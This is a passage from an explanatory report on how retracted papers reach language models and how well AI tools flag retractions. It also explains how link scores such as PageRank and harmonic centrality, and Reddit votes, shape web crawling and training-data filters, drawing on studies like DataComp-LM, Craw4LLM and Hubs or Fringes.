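Retracted work also reaches readers and language models through Wikipedia, which the models draw on heavily. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of English-language articles. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards with no warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

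The citations that needed fixing went unfixed for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as fixed only when an editor removed it or put a warning in the body of the article. The delay would look shorter if they had also counted labels in the reference list, but their rule is sensible because most ordinary readers probably never look at the references.

Citations to retracted papers were fixed faster if RetractionBot, a program that labels retracted references, had flagged them. They took longer to fix if the retracted paper had more academic citations. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. If so, a high citation count delays correction by making a retracted paper look trustworthy. However, the study shows only an association, and highly cited papers may differ in other ways.

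### What models know without looking anything up

Retracted papers are common in at least one public training dataset. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction. An AI model did the checking, so the exact share is uncertain. Gracia did not test whether these papers affected any model's answers.

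In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the papers had attracted wide attention online, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when a model correctly recognised a retraction, the reasons it gave were usually partly or completely wrong.

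All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would have produced fewer than one such agreement, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. The models had evidently learned about some retractions, perhaps from news stories and other papers that discussed them. In many of the failures, the model wrote that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, so it may have searched that text for a label instead of using what it had learned.

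Thelwall gave the models the titles and abstracts of about 34,000 papers from eight journals, nearly all of them unretracted, and got 28 false claims of retraction among about 48,800 usable answers. That error rate is low, but because retractions are also rare, most flags could still be wrong. If journals have retracted one paper in a thousand and a model recognises 15% of those, then among 100,000 papers it would correctly flag 15 and wrongly flag about 57, so roughly four out of five flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags would probably be higher for obscure papers, because Thelwall had picked famous retractions to give the models their best chance.

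The models also could not make up for this by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors of method, the answer was yes for about 97% or more in every journal. Even if the model flagged every unsound paper, its warning would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so would be little evidence that a paper was unsound.

In an earlier study, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. They asked about each paper 30 times without mentioning retraction, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or criticisms. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* adds that most of the papers received high scores, as world-leading or internationally excellent work. Users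 who ask for a summary or an assessment are also unlikely to ask about retraction.

Chatbots can also wrongly flag papers as retracted because of their author's reputation. In 2025 Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 unretracted ones by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

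### Tools that search the literature

A tool that searches could check whether a paper has been retracted, but several research tools did not in 2025. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test that June with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit referenced 5 of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none noted a retraction.

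Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In a repeat test in August, it cited 5 of the retracted papers, down from 18. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and that it was still gathering other sources of retraction data. The Allen Institute for AI said that ScholarQA, which has since become part of Asta, did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied only that it does not claim to be completely accurate.

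In a larger comparison published in May 2026, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recent ones. They ran the tests from June to September 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. They counted a paper as handled correctly only if all five answers were right.

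| Tool and version | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in topic searches without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity (July 2025) | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 |

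The three research tools scored zero, but the gap looks smaller in the last column. In topic searches, Consensus and ScienceOS let through as many retracted papers as Claude and Perplexity did, so their zeros must come partly from the other questions, such as whether a journal had retracted a named paper. A general chatbot with web access may be better placed to answer that. A tool could also pass the first two questions by failing to find the paper. Labenbacher and colleagues separately tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, and it handled 2 of 13 papers fully correctly.

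These systematic tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The evidence from 2026 is anecdotal. In October, for *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on two topics. For soy labels, it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017. For an immune-system protein, it recommended as the "one authoritative citation" a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data, which had 529 citations, 60 of them from after the retraction. Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the problem persisted.

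### Where the warning gets lost

A retraction notice can fail to reach a language model for several reasons. The model may have finished training before the journal retracted the paper. Its training data may include an early copy of the paper, from a preprint server or a personal website, that nobody updated. A search tool may have an up-to-date paper index that was never linked to a retraction database. Even when the index marks the paper as retracted, the program that passes the text to the model may leave that label out.

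*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by Aaron Tay, a librarian who tests AI research assistants, compares a famous retraction with a little-known one. Ai2 ScholarQA explained the criticism and retraction of the famous paper, probably because other articles in its index discussed them, but it summarised the little-known paper without a warning. Undermind did the opposite, and Tay traced the difference to whether the title in its records contained the word "RETRACTED". The scite assistant could summarise a paper without a warning even though scite's own search page labelled it as retracted.

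Some tools seemed to push retracted papers far down their rankings. Tay had to search hard to make the little-known paper appear, but the famous one came up easily. He speculates that the famous paper's other signals, including more than 40 citations, made up for the penalty for retraction, but two papers are too few to tell.

### How a retraction check works

The basic check needs no language model:

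1. The program finds the paper's DOI, its unique identifier, in the search record or in a PDF that the user has uploaded. If there is no DOI, it can match the title and year, which is less exact. In Gracia's test of such matching, 145 of 150 matches were correct.
2. It looks up the identifier in a recent copy of the Retraction Watch data. It has to repeat this regularly, because journals keep retracting old papers. In 2020 one journal withdrew a paper from 1975.
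3. It removes the paper or marks it. Tay recommends removal by default, with an option to keep retracted papers for historical questions.
4. If the paper stays, ordinary code adds the word "retracted" to the citation in the answer, and the language model receives the notice along with the paper.

Giving the model the retraction notice probably helps. Gracia tested this with corrections to EU laws, showing five models the original and corrected wording of the same passage. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When dated labels identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. However, Gracia asked the models directly which version applied. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page and asked only for a summary, neither ChatGPT's o3 model nor Gemini 2.5 Pro warned him, which is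 a good reason to have ordinary code add the label.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well an AI research system handles retractions:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1. A system that supports its claims with 20 citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95. Because retractions are rare, most systems would score close to 1 on ordinary questions, so the score is informative mainly in fields with many retractions. It also treats a retracted paper that supports the main conclusion the same as one that supports a minor detail.

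No database of retractions is complete. OpenAlex marked 392 of Gracia's 397 papers as retracted, but all 397 were already in the Retraction Watch data. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive, because people have to check the entries by hand. Publishers also use labels such as "correction" and "expression of concern" inconsistently, and developers have to choose how their programs handle each one.

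### Unsound papers that no journal has retracted

Although a retraction is usually strong evidence against a paper, the lack of one is little reason to trust it. Suppose half of the findings in a field are unsound, roughly what the replication projects found in social science, and journals retract one paper in a thousand, and only unsound ones. Learning that a paper has not been retracted then raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 50.05%.

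Furman and colleagues found that retractions were most frequent among highly cited papers, and they treat attention as a key predictor of retraction. Highly cited papers have more readers who might spot an error, so this finding doesn't show that they are less reliable. The same error in a little-read paper may never be caught.

Journals can be slow to act even when critics report a problem. Of the 172 trials by Asemi that Studd and his colleagues reported in 2019, 70 still had no notice of any kind in their 2026 analysis. A tool that checked all 172 against a list of retractions would remove 23 and keep the other 149.

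## Web links as a guide to what to crawl and train on

Most web pages have no journal that could retract them. A crawler also has to choose which pages to fetch before reading them, when it has little information about each page except the links that point to it. Crawlers that collect AI training text therefore score pages or whole sites by their position in the web graph, the map of which sites link to which. They took this method from search engines, which faced a similar problem in the 1990s.

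### How PageRank works

PageRank, the best-known link score, grew out of the study of academic citations. A plain citation count treats all citations alike. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin proposed giving more weight to citations from influential journals. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page applied a similar idea to web links and built the Google search engine on it.

PageRank imagines someone who surfs the web at random. At each step, with probability d (usually 0.85), the surfer clicks a random link on the current page. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run:

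PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The first term is the page's share of the random jumps. The second term is the score it receives through links, with each page dividing its own score equally among the pages it links to. A page with no outgoing links would trap the surfer, so programs usually treat it as if it linked to every page.

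Suppose there are four pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. Each page starts with a score of 0.25, and the formula turns these scores into new ones. In the first round, C receives half of A's score and all of B's and D's, so its new score is 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.569. Repeating the calculation with the new scores gives the following values:

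| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.569 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.195 | 0.393 | 0.038 |
| Stable value | 0.373 | 0.196 | 0.394 | 0.038 |

By the twentieth round, no score changes by more than 0.0001. A and B have one inbound link each, but A's score is nearly twice B's. A's link comes from C, which has the highest score and passes all of it to A, while B's link comes from A, which splits its score between B and C. The calculation uses only the links, so the scores would be the same if every statement on C were false.

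Brin and Page presented PageRank as a measure of a page's importance and of the attention people give it. They suggested that counting inbound links gives a rough idea of a page's quality, but did not claim that it shows whether the page is true. They also noted that web pages, unlike academic papers, go through no review, and that a simple program can create huge numbers of pages to inflate link counts. Link farms, which are networks of sites built to link to one another, inflate counts this way.

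### Harmonic centrality and betweenness

Two other link scores matter for AI training. Harmonic centrality measures how close a page is to all the others. Every other page adds 1 divided by the fewest clicks needed to get from it to the page being scored, or 0 if there is no route. In the example, C can be reached in one click from each of the other three pages, so it scores 3. B can be reached in one click from A, two from C and three from D, so it scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83.

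Betweenness centrality measures how often a page lies on the shortest routes between other pages. For each pair of other pages, it takes the share of the shortest routes between them that pass through the page, and adds up these shares. A page with high betweenness connects parts of the web that would otherwise be far apart.

| Page | Inbound links | PageRank | Harmonic centrality | Betweenness |
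|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.373 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.196 | 1.83 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.394 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks first on all three scores, but B's rank varies. B's harmonic centrality is almost as high as A's, while its betweenness is zero, like D's, because no shortest route runs through B.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Link scores affect AI training mainly through Common Crawl. Burns cites a Mozilla Foundation finding that 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens (word fragments) for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 predecessor to ChatGPT.

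Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer about how the project chooses what to crawl for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. For some years the project relied on lists of addresses donated by other companies. As the donations dwindled, it automated the choice, and since 2017 it has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a score based on the links between domains. A domain with a higher score is more likely to be in a crawl and has more of its pages fetched. The crawler also raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while. The cut-off score depends on a monthly quota.

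Common Crawl scores whole domains rather than individual pages. In a mailing-list thread, *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files* (Patel, 2020), Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that a domain's rank determines how many pages and subdomains the crawler may fetch from it. Common Crawl had considered ranking individual pages, but one monthly crawl contained links to about 50 billion different addresses, and a graph that large would have been very hard to build. Careful and careless articles on the same site therefore start with the same domain score.

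Some research supported the choice of harmonic centrality. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, quotes researchers who compared centrality measures and found it an excellent general-purpose one. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that it is also better than the alternatives at avoiding spam, which matters because a crawler can get stuck in a network of junk pages that link to one another. Staff still have to watch for such traps and step in by hand.

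The director gave Baack another reason to follow the ranking. The crawl had about three billion pages, and he expected one ten times larger to be of lower quality because it would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more "junk". He was assuming that well-linked sites have better pages.

### Whether central sites have better pages

Ostendorff (2026), a researcher at Common Crawl, has since tested this assumption in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. He took about three million documents from the crawl of February and March 2024, covering about 530,000 hosts (single named sites, such as en.wikipedia.org). He scored every document with ten classifiers that developers use to select training text. Six predict how useful a text is for training, and four score its topic, such as science or medicine.

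He then simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the pages. One visited hosts in random order, and another visited those with the highest harmonic centrality first. A third, ideal crawl started with the hosts that had the largest share of high-scoring pages, which is impossible in practice because those shares aren't known before crawling. The centrality crawl found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as the random crawl, depending on the classifier, and the ideal crawl found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. If 5% of a million pages score highly, a random crawl of 100,000 pages finds 5,000 of them, the centrality crawl finds 3,500 to 9,000, and the ideal crawl finds 20,000 to 40,000.

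When high-scoring pages are this rare, these multiples are close to likelihood ratios. Centrality is therefore weak evidence that a page will score highly, and for some classifiers it is evidence that it won't. PageRank did no better, finding 1.56 times as many high-scoring pages as random order under one classifier and 0.73 times as many under the classifier from *DataComp-LM*, the benchmark for choosing training data. Crawling central hosts first also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk), from 422 to 223.

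Noise in the classifiers' scores does not alone explain these results. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, and a good signal could detect those differences. Ostendorff estimates that a perfect signal could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with a host's measured score, whereas the correlation with harmonic centrality ranged from about −0.08 to +0.21 across the classifiers.

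### The effect of language

Language explains part of the weak correlation. The *DataComp-LM* classifier was trained on English text but scores non-English hosts far higher than English ones, with a median of 0.29 against 0.0005. The two groups also tend to differ in centrality. These differences make the correlation between centrality and the classifier's score negative when Ostendorff pools all hosts (−0.083), even though it is slightly positive among English hosts (+0.064) and among the others (+0.017), an example of Simpson's paradox.

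Among English hosts only, centrality correlated positively with every classifier's score, up to 0.24 for one that detects educational text. Link scores might therefore be somewhat more useful to a crawler that compares sites only with others in the same language, though Ostendorff did not test this and a correlation of 0.24 is still weak. The classifier scores may also be a poor measure of quality if most of an English-trained classifier's high scores go to text in other languages.

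### Sampling a few pages

Reading a few pages from a site predicts the quality of its other pages much better than counting the links to it. In Ostendorff's data, the share of high-scoring pages in a sample of three from a host correlated at 0.53 with the share among its remaining pages, and sampling five pages raised this only to 0.57. He simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from every host, scores them, and then crawls the most promising hosts in full. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as a crawler that visited every host to the same shallow depth. With larger budgets, the advantage fell to 1.7 times. Using harmonic centrality to choose which hosts to crawl in depth made hardly any difference.

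Ostendorff also examined what Common Crawl had fetched from 5.7 million hosts. The share of a host's known pages that the crawler had fetched had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the share that passed a quality filter. He estimates that the crawler left out about 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses it already had. About 62% of them were on 370,000 hosts, 6.5% of the total. About 80% of hosts could not be labeled by type, but among those that could, news publishers and scholarly repositories stood out.

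The negative correlation may partly reflect site size. A crawler can fetch all of a ten-page brochure site more easily than all of a newspaper site with a million articles, so low coverage doesn't always mean the crawler gave a host too low a priority. The figure of 58 million also assumes that the missing pages resemble the fetched ones.

More generally, the simulations are limited because they only reorder pages that Common Crawl had already found. A real crawler discovers new sites by following links, so a central site with dull pages may still lead it to good ones. Common Crawl also aims for a broad sample of the web and never set out to collect training text for language models. Ostendorff regards the mismatch as expected, not as a fault.

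### Training models on well-linked text

Ostendorff trained no models. Three other studies did, and selecting the best-linked text did not improve the results in any of them.

For *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues sorted a large body of web text into five equal groups by the PageRank of each host. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each group and another on a random sample of all five. The model trained on the random sample scored 27.8 on the benchmark's main group of tests. The other five scored between 26.1 and 27.3, and the one trained on the group with the highest PageRank scored lowest. In a related comparison, filtering with the benchmark's best text classifier gave 30.2.

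The five groups show no steady trend, so low PageRank does not seem to be an advantage either. All five may have scored below the mixture because each covered a narrower range of sites. Ostendorff suggests another explanation for the weak results, that PageRank does go with higher scores within a single top-level domain but pooling the domains hides this. The gaps are small, and Li and colleagues say they could not fully explore how much scores vary between training runs.

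In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested inbound links as a way to choose which pages to crawl. They simulated crawls of 20 million pages within a snapshot of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine. All the crawlers started from random seed pages and followed links outward. When choosing the next page, one prioritized pages with many inbound links, one chose at random, and one prioritized pages that the *DataComp-LM* classifier scored highly. The researchers trained a small model on each crawl and compared it with a model trained on the 10% of the whole snapshot that the classifier scored highest.

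The model trained on pages crawled by inbound links reached 69.5% of the ideal model's score, compared with 78.1% for the random crawl and 95.3% for the classifier-guided crawl. On world-knowledge questions, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the link-based model scored 16.7 and the random-crawl model 19.3. The gap in overall score narrowed when the link-based and random crawlers fetched twice as many pages and kept the better half, with their models reaching 83.3% and 87.7% of the ideal score, respectively. The link-based crawl would have had to fetch an estimated 96 million pages, nearly five times as many, to match the classifier-guided crawl.

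This test favored links in one respect, since the simulated crawler knew every page's true number of inbound links in advance. But Yu and colleagues counted links to individual pages, whereas Common Crawl scores whole domains by harmonic centrality. Their result shows that a simple link count is a poor guide for this purpose, and is only indirect evidence about Common Crawl's policy.

The heavily linked pages may have done badly because many links have nothing to do with a page's content. Websites link to home pages, login screens and social media accounts from every page they publish. In a graph of nearly 14 million hosts, Facebook, Google and YouTube have the highest betweenness, and Wikipedia ranks tenth. The hosts ranked above Wikipedia include gmpg.org, which describes a small web standard that many blog templates link to automatically, and three little-known sites whose sampled text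 includes a promotion for an airport shuttle and an introduction to business marketing.

### Mixing the centre with the periphery

That list comes from *Hubs or Fringes* by Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), who did find a way to choose better training text with link scores. They selected text from Common Crawl in various ways and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each selection. A score close to PageRank again failed to beat random sampling, as did taking text only from the most central hosts by betweenness. But when half the text came from the most central hosts and half from the least central, the average score over 23 tests rose from 39.8% to 41.4%.

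They then combined this method, called WebGraphMix, with the *DataComp-LM* classifier. For the central half, they multiplied each document's centrality score by its classifier score and kept the documents with the highest results. For the peripheral half, they divided centrality by the classifier score and kept the lowest, which favours documents with few links but high classifier scores. This raised the average to 43.8%, compared with 42.3% for the classifier alone.

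| Text selected | Average of 23 tests (%) | Factual tests (%) | Trivia questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.8 | 34.2 | 15.3 |
| Highest PageRank-like score | 39.6 | 34.8 | 15.0 |
| Most central hosts (betweenness) | 39.4 | 33.9 | 10.1 |
| Least central hosts (betweenness) | 40.0 | 35.4 | 14.5 |
| Half most central, half least central | 41.4 | 35.4 | 13.0 |
| Highest classifier score | 42.3 | 38.9 | 26.8 |
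| Classifier combined with the half-and-half mix | 43.8 | 39.7 | 27.1 |

The gain from the mix alone warrants some caution. More than half of it comes from three of the 23 tests: a set of commonsense questions, a bracket-matching exercise and a set of logic problems from the US law school entrance exam. Badoni and colleagues report a single score for each selection and don't estimate how much it would vary if they retrained the model. With a smaller model of about 400 million parameters, the best mix beat random text by only 0.1 points. They take the larger gain in the larger model as a sign that the method improves with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

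The gain from combining the two signals looks more reliable. Badoni and colleagues tried 18 combinations in the larger model, and all of them beat the classifier alone by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But all 18 were compared with the same single classifier-only run, so if that run scored low by chance, they would all look better than they are.

### Why the periphery helped with facts

Text from the least central hosts raised the average on the factual tests from 34.2% to 35.4%. Badoni and colleagues think these hosts hold more specialised knowledge. A language model can answer a factual question only if its training text contained the fact or something close to it. Well-known facts appear all over the web, so almost any large sample will include them, but obscure ones may appear only on a few small sites that a selection of central hosts leaves out.

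The hosts in their sample fit this explanation. The peripheral ones include a company that deals with a particular financial regulation and a site with workshop material on sex education. The central ones supply social media posts, video descriptions and professional profiles, which contain few facts likely to appear on an exam. The benefit might therefore come partly from leaving out social media. Removing the social media sites from the central selection and training again would test this, but Badoni and colleagues did not do so, and their explanation remains a hypothesis.

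The individual test results only partly support it. One of the six "factual" tests consists of law school logic problems, which test reasoning rather than knowledge. This test accounts for nearly half of the gain from the least central hosts and almost four-fifths of the gain from the half-and-half mix. It has only 230 problems, and the model trained on the least central hosts solved just eight more than the one trained on random text, a difference that could easily be luck.

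A second measure, Katz centrality, provides better evidence. It counts all the chains of links that lead to a host and gives longer chains less weight. Text from the least central hosts by this measure raised scores on all five remaining factual tests, by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

The clearest effect is the harm from training only on central hosts. The model trained on the hosts with the highest betweenness answered 10.1% of 2,117 trivia questions correctly, compared with 15.3% for the model trained on random text, a difference of about 110 questions. Even the successful half-and-half mix did worse on trivia than random text. It seems safer to conclude that relying on central hosts makes a model miss some obscure knowledge than that peripheral hosts are especially good sources of it.

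The classifier mattered far more than links here, raising the trivia score to 26.8%. Even if peripheral pages help with facts, this would show that they cover more of the facts in the tests, not that a larger share of their claims is true. A small site can be the only source for an obscure fact and still be wrong about much else.

### Benchmark accuracy and truth

All four studies use "quality" in the benchmark sense. Ostendorff says so directly and relies on classifier scores, while the other three use test results. None checks whether pages on central hosts are more accurate than pages on peripheral ones, so they don't establish the likelihood ratio of a link score for reliability.

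Test scores have some connection with truth, since a model trained on false chemistry would presumably do worse on science exams. But the accuracy of the training text affects scores only on topics the questions cover, and many of the 23 tests barely depend on facts, including those on bracket matching, pronouns and identifying languages. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use in choosing training text, which suggests that what helps a model on benchmarks differs from what a careful reader would look for.

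The studies do not report how truthful the resulting models are, either. *DataComp-LM* includes 219 questions on whether a model can tell popular misconceptions from the truth in its wider suite of 53 tests, but it gives no separate result on these questions for the models trained on text selected by PageRank. It reports only the average for the whole suite, which was 12.9 for the top fifth by PageRank and 14.6 for the unfiltered text.

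Questions about misconceptions would be an especially good test of link scores, because a popular mistake may well appear on many popular sites. The test would also take fairly few resources, since Common Crawl publishes its link scores, the *DataComp-LM* training recipe is public, and each of Badoni and colleagues' larger models took about 90 hours to train on four graphics processors. Models of this size might do little better than guessing on such questions, so the comparison would probably need larger ones.

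Links may be more useful for detecting the worst sites than for ranking the rest. Ostendorff cites research from 2007 showing that a spam detector works better when it uses links as well as text. A more recent project, CrediBench, trains a model on the web graph to predict a site's credibility. Such systems learn from examples which link patterns are associated with spam or low credibility, whereas ranking sites by PageRank or harmonic centrality assumes that well-connected sites are better.

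## Votes and shares in training data and feedback

Voting takes one click, less effort than adding a link to a web page, so forums and apps collect huge numbers of votes. Developers have used these votes to choose training text, teach models which answers people prefer, and adjust chatbots already in use.

### From upvotes to a filter

An early example is WebText, the training set for OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019). Radford and colleagues wanted pages that people had already screened, because much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and checking it by hand would have cost too much. They collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's score of upvotes minus downvotes. About 8 million documents remained after cleaning. A Reddit post starts with one point, so two upvotes from other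 users could be enough to admit a page. Radford and colleagues treated the score as a sign that users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", and did not claim that it showed whether the page was accurate.

Reddit users have voted on only a tiny part of the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to find similar pages elsewhere, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes. A vote affects pages that nobody voted on in the following way:

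1. Upvotes lift a link over the cut-off, and the linked page becomes a positive example. OpenAI also used Wikipedia and books as positive examples.
2. Unfiltered Common Crawl pages serve as negative examples.
3. A program turns each document into a list of word counts, and a statistical model learns a weight for each word. Words that are more typical of the positive examples tend to get higher weights.
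4. For a new page, the model adds up the weights of its words and converts the total into a score s between 0 and 1.
5. The pipeline keeps the page with probability (2 − s)^(−α), where a larger α makes the filter stricter.

The last step lets some low-scoring pages through on purpose. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same rule with α = 3. A page with a score of 1 always stayed, a page with 0.5 had a 30% chance of staying, and a page with 0 had a 12.5% chance. The filter kept 24% of the crawled documents. Its only positive examples came from OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText, so it depended entirely on Reddit links.

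None of these classifiers was trained on pages that Reddit users had voted down. Leaving those pages out discarded much of the information in the votes, so the classifiers could not learn how popular links differ from unpopular ones.

The same is true of the *DataComp-LM* classifier. Half of its 200,000 positive examples were synthetic instructions, and the rest came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), the Reddit forum for simple explanations. For each question, Li and colleagues took the answer with the highest karma, or the longest if there was a tie. They used only questions with at least three comments, the best of which had to score at least 5. Again, the negative examples were random web pages, not bad answers from the same forum.

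*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise this classifier's score the most. They include "Why", "Answer:", "ELI5" and "Edit:", which forum users add when they change a post. These words help identify a question-and-answer thread, but a wrong explanation is about as likely to contain them as a right one.

The older Reddit signal did worse on benchmarks. When Li and colleagues used OpenWebText2 as the reference set, the model scored 34.7 on the main group of tests, compared with 37.5 for a GPT-3-style mixture and 41.0 for ELI5 and instructions. This comparison does not separate the effects of the ELI5 answers and the synthetic instructions, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed.

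### Does the filter favour reliable news?

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested this directly by rebuilding the GPT-3 filter from its published description. As positive examples, they used equal amounts of text from Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText. They then scored with it about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site classed as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it classed as unreliable.

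The scores of reliable and unreliable articles had almost the same distribution (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles above any cut-off differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. A cut-off that kept half of the reliable articles would also keep between 48% and 52% of the unreliable ones, a likelihood ratio very close to 1. The ratio could be further from 1 at a very strict cut-off, since keeping 5% of one group and 3% of the other is also a gap of 2 points.

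The ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish many accurate articles, so the test would miss some of a filter's ability to detect false claims. But a filter that strongly rewarded accuracy should still have shown a larger gap. One likely reason the gap wasn't larger is that both groups of outlets write in the style of news. Mainstream news sites dominate the open copy of WebText, where 1% of domains supply 75% of the documents.

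Other results also suggest that the filter responds mainly to style and subject. In opinion pieces from US high school newspapers, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, after controlling for length and pronouns. Among essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter also tended to score Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

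### What recent pipelines use

Recent pipelines still use votes, but mostly alongside other signals. The positive examples for the *Olmo 3* classifier include ELI5, synthetic instructions and two collections of chatbot conversations. *FLUX* (2026) keeps a page if it passes either the *DataComp-LM* classifier or one that follows *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions.

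Other developers use a language model to judge documents. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese language models, used a large model to rate 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to imitate the ratings and applied these classifiers to the whole collection. Reflection labelled several hundred thousand documents to train its own classifier for the Beam model.

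A language model's rating may be no better a sign of accuracy than a vote. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its "educational" score enough to get it past the filter. The paper warns that someone could use this to promote an agenda.

Filters of any kind may also matter less as developers use more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, including one made with the *DataComp-LM* classifier. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. They measured how well the models predicted other text, not whether the models' statements were true. They acknowledge that false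 text could do harm if it looks just like good text, though they did not find much of it in Common Crawl.

### Votes as examples of preference

Votes can also teach a model to compare answers. Developers often train a preference model, which gives each answer a score r, and then adjust a chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Training requires many pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, but forums already hold millions of answers with votes.

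Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer as

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.

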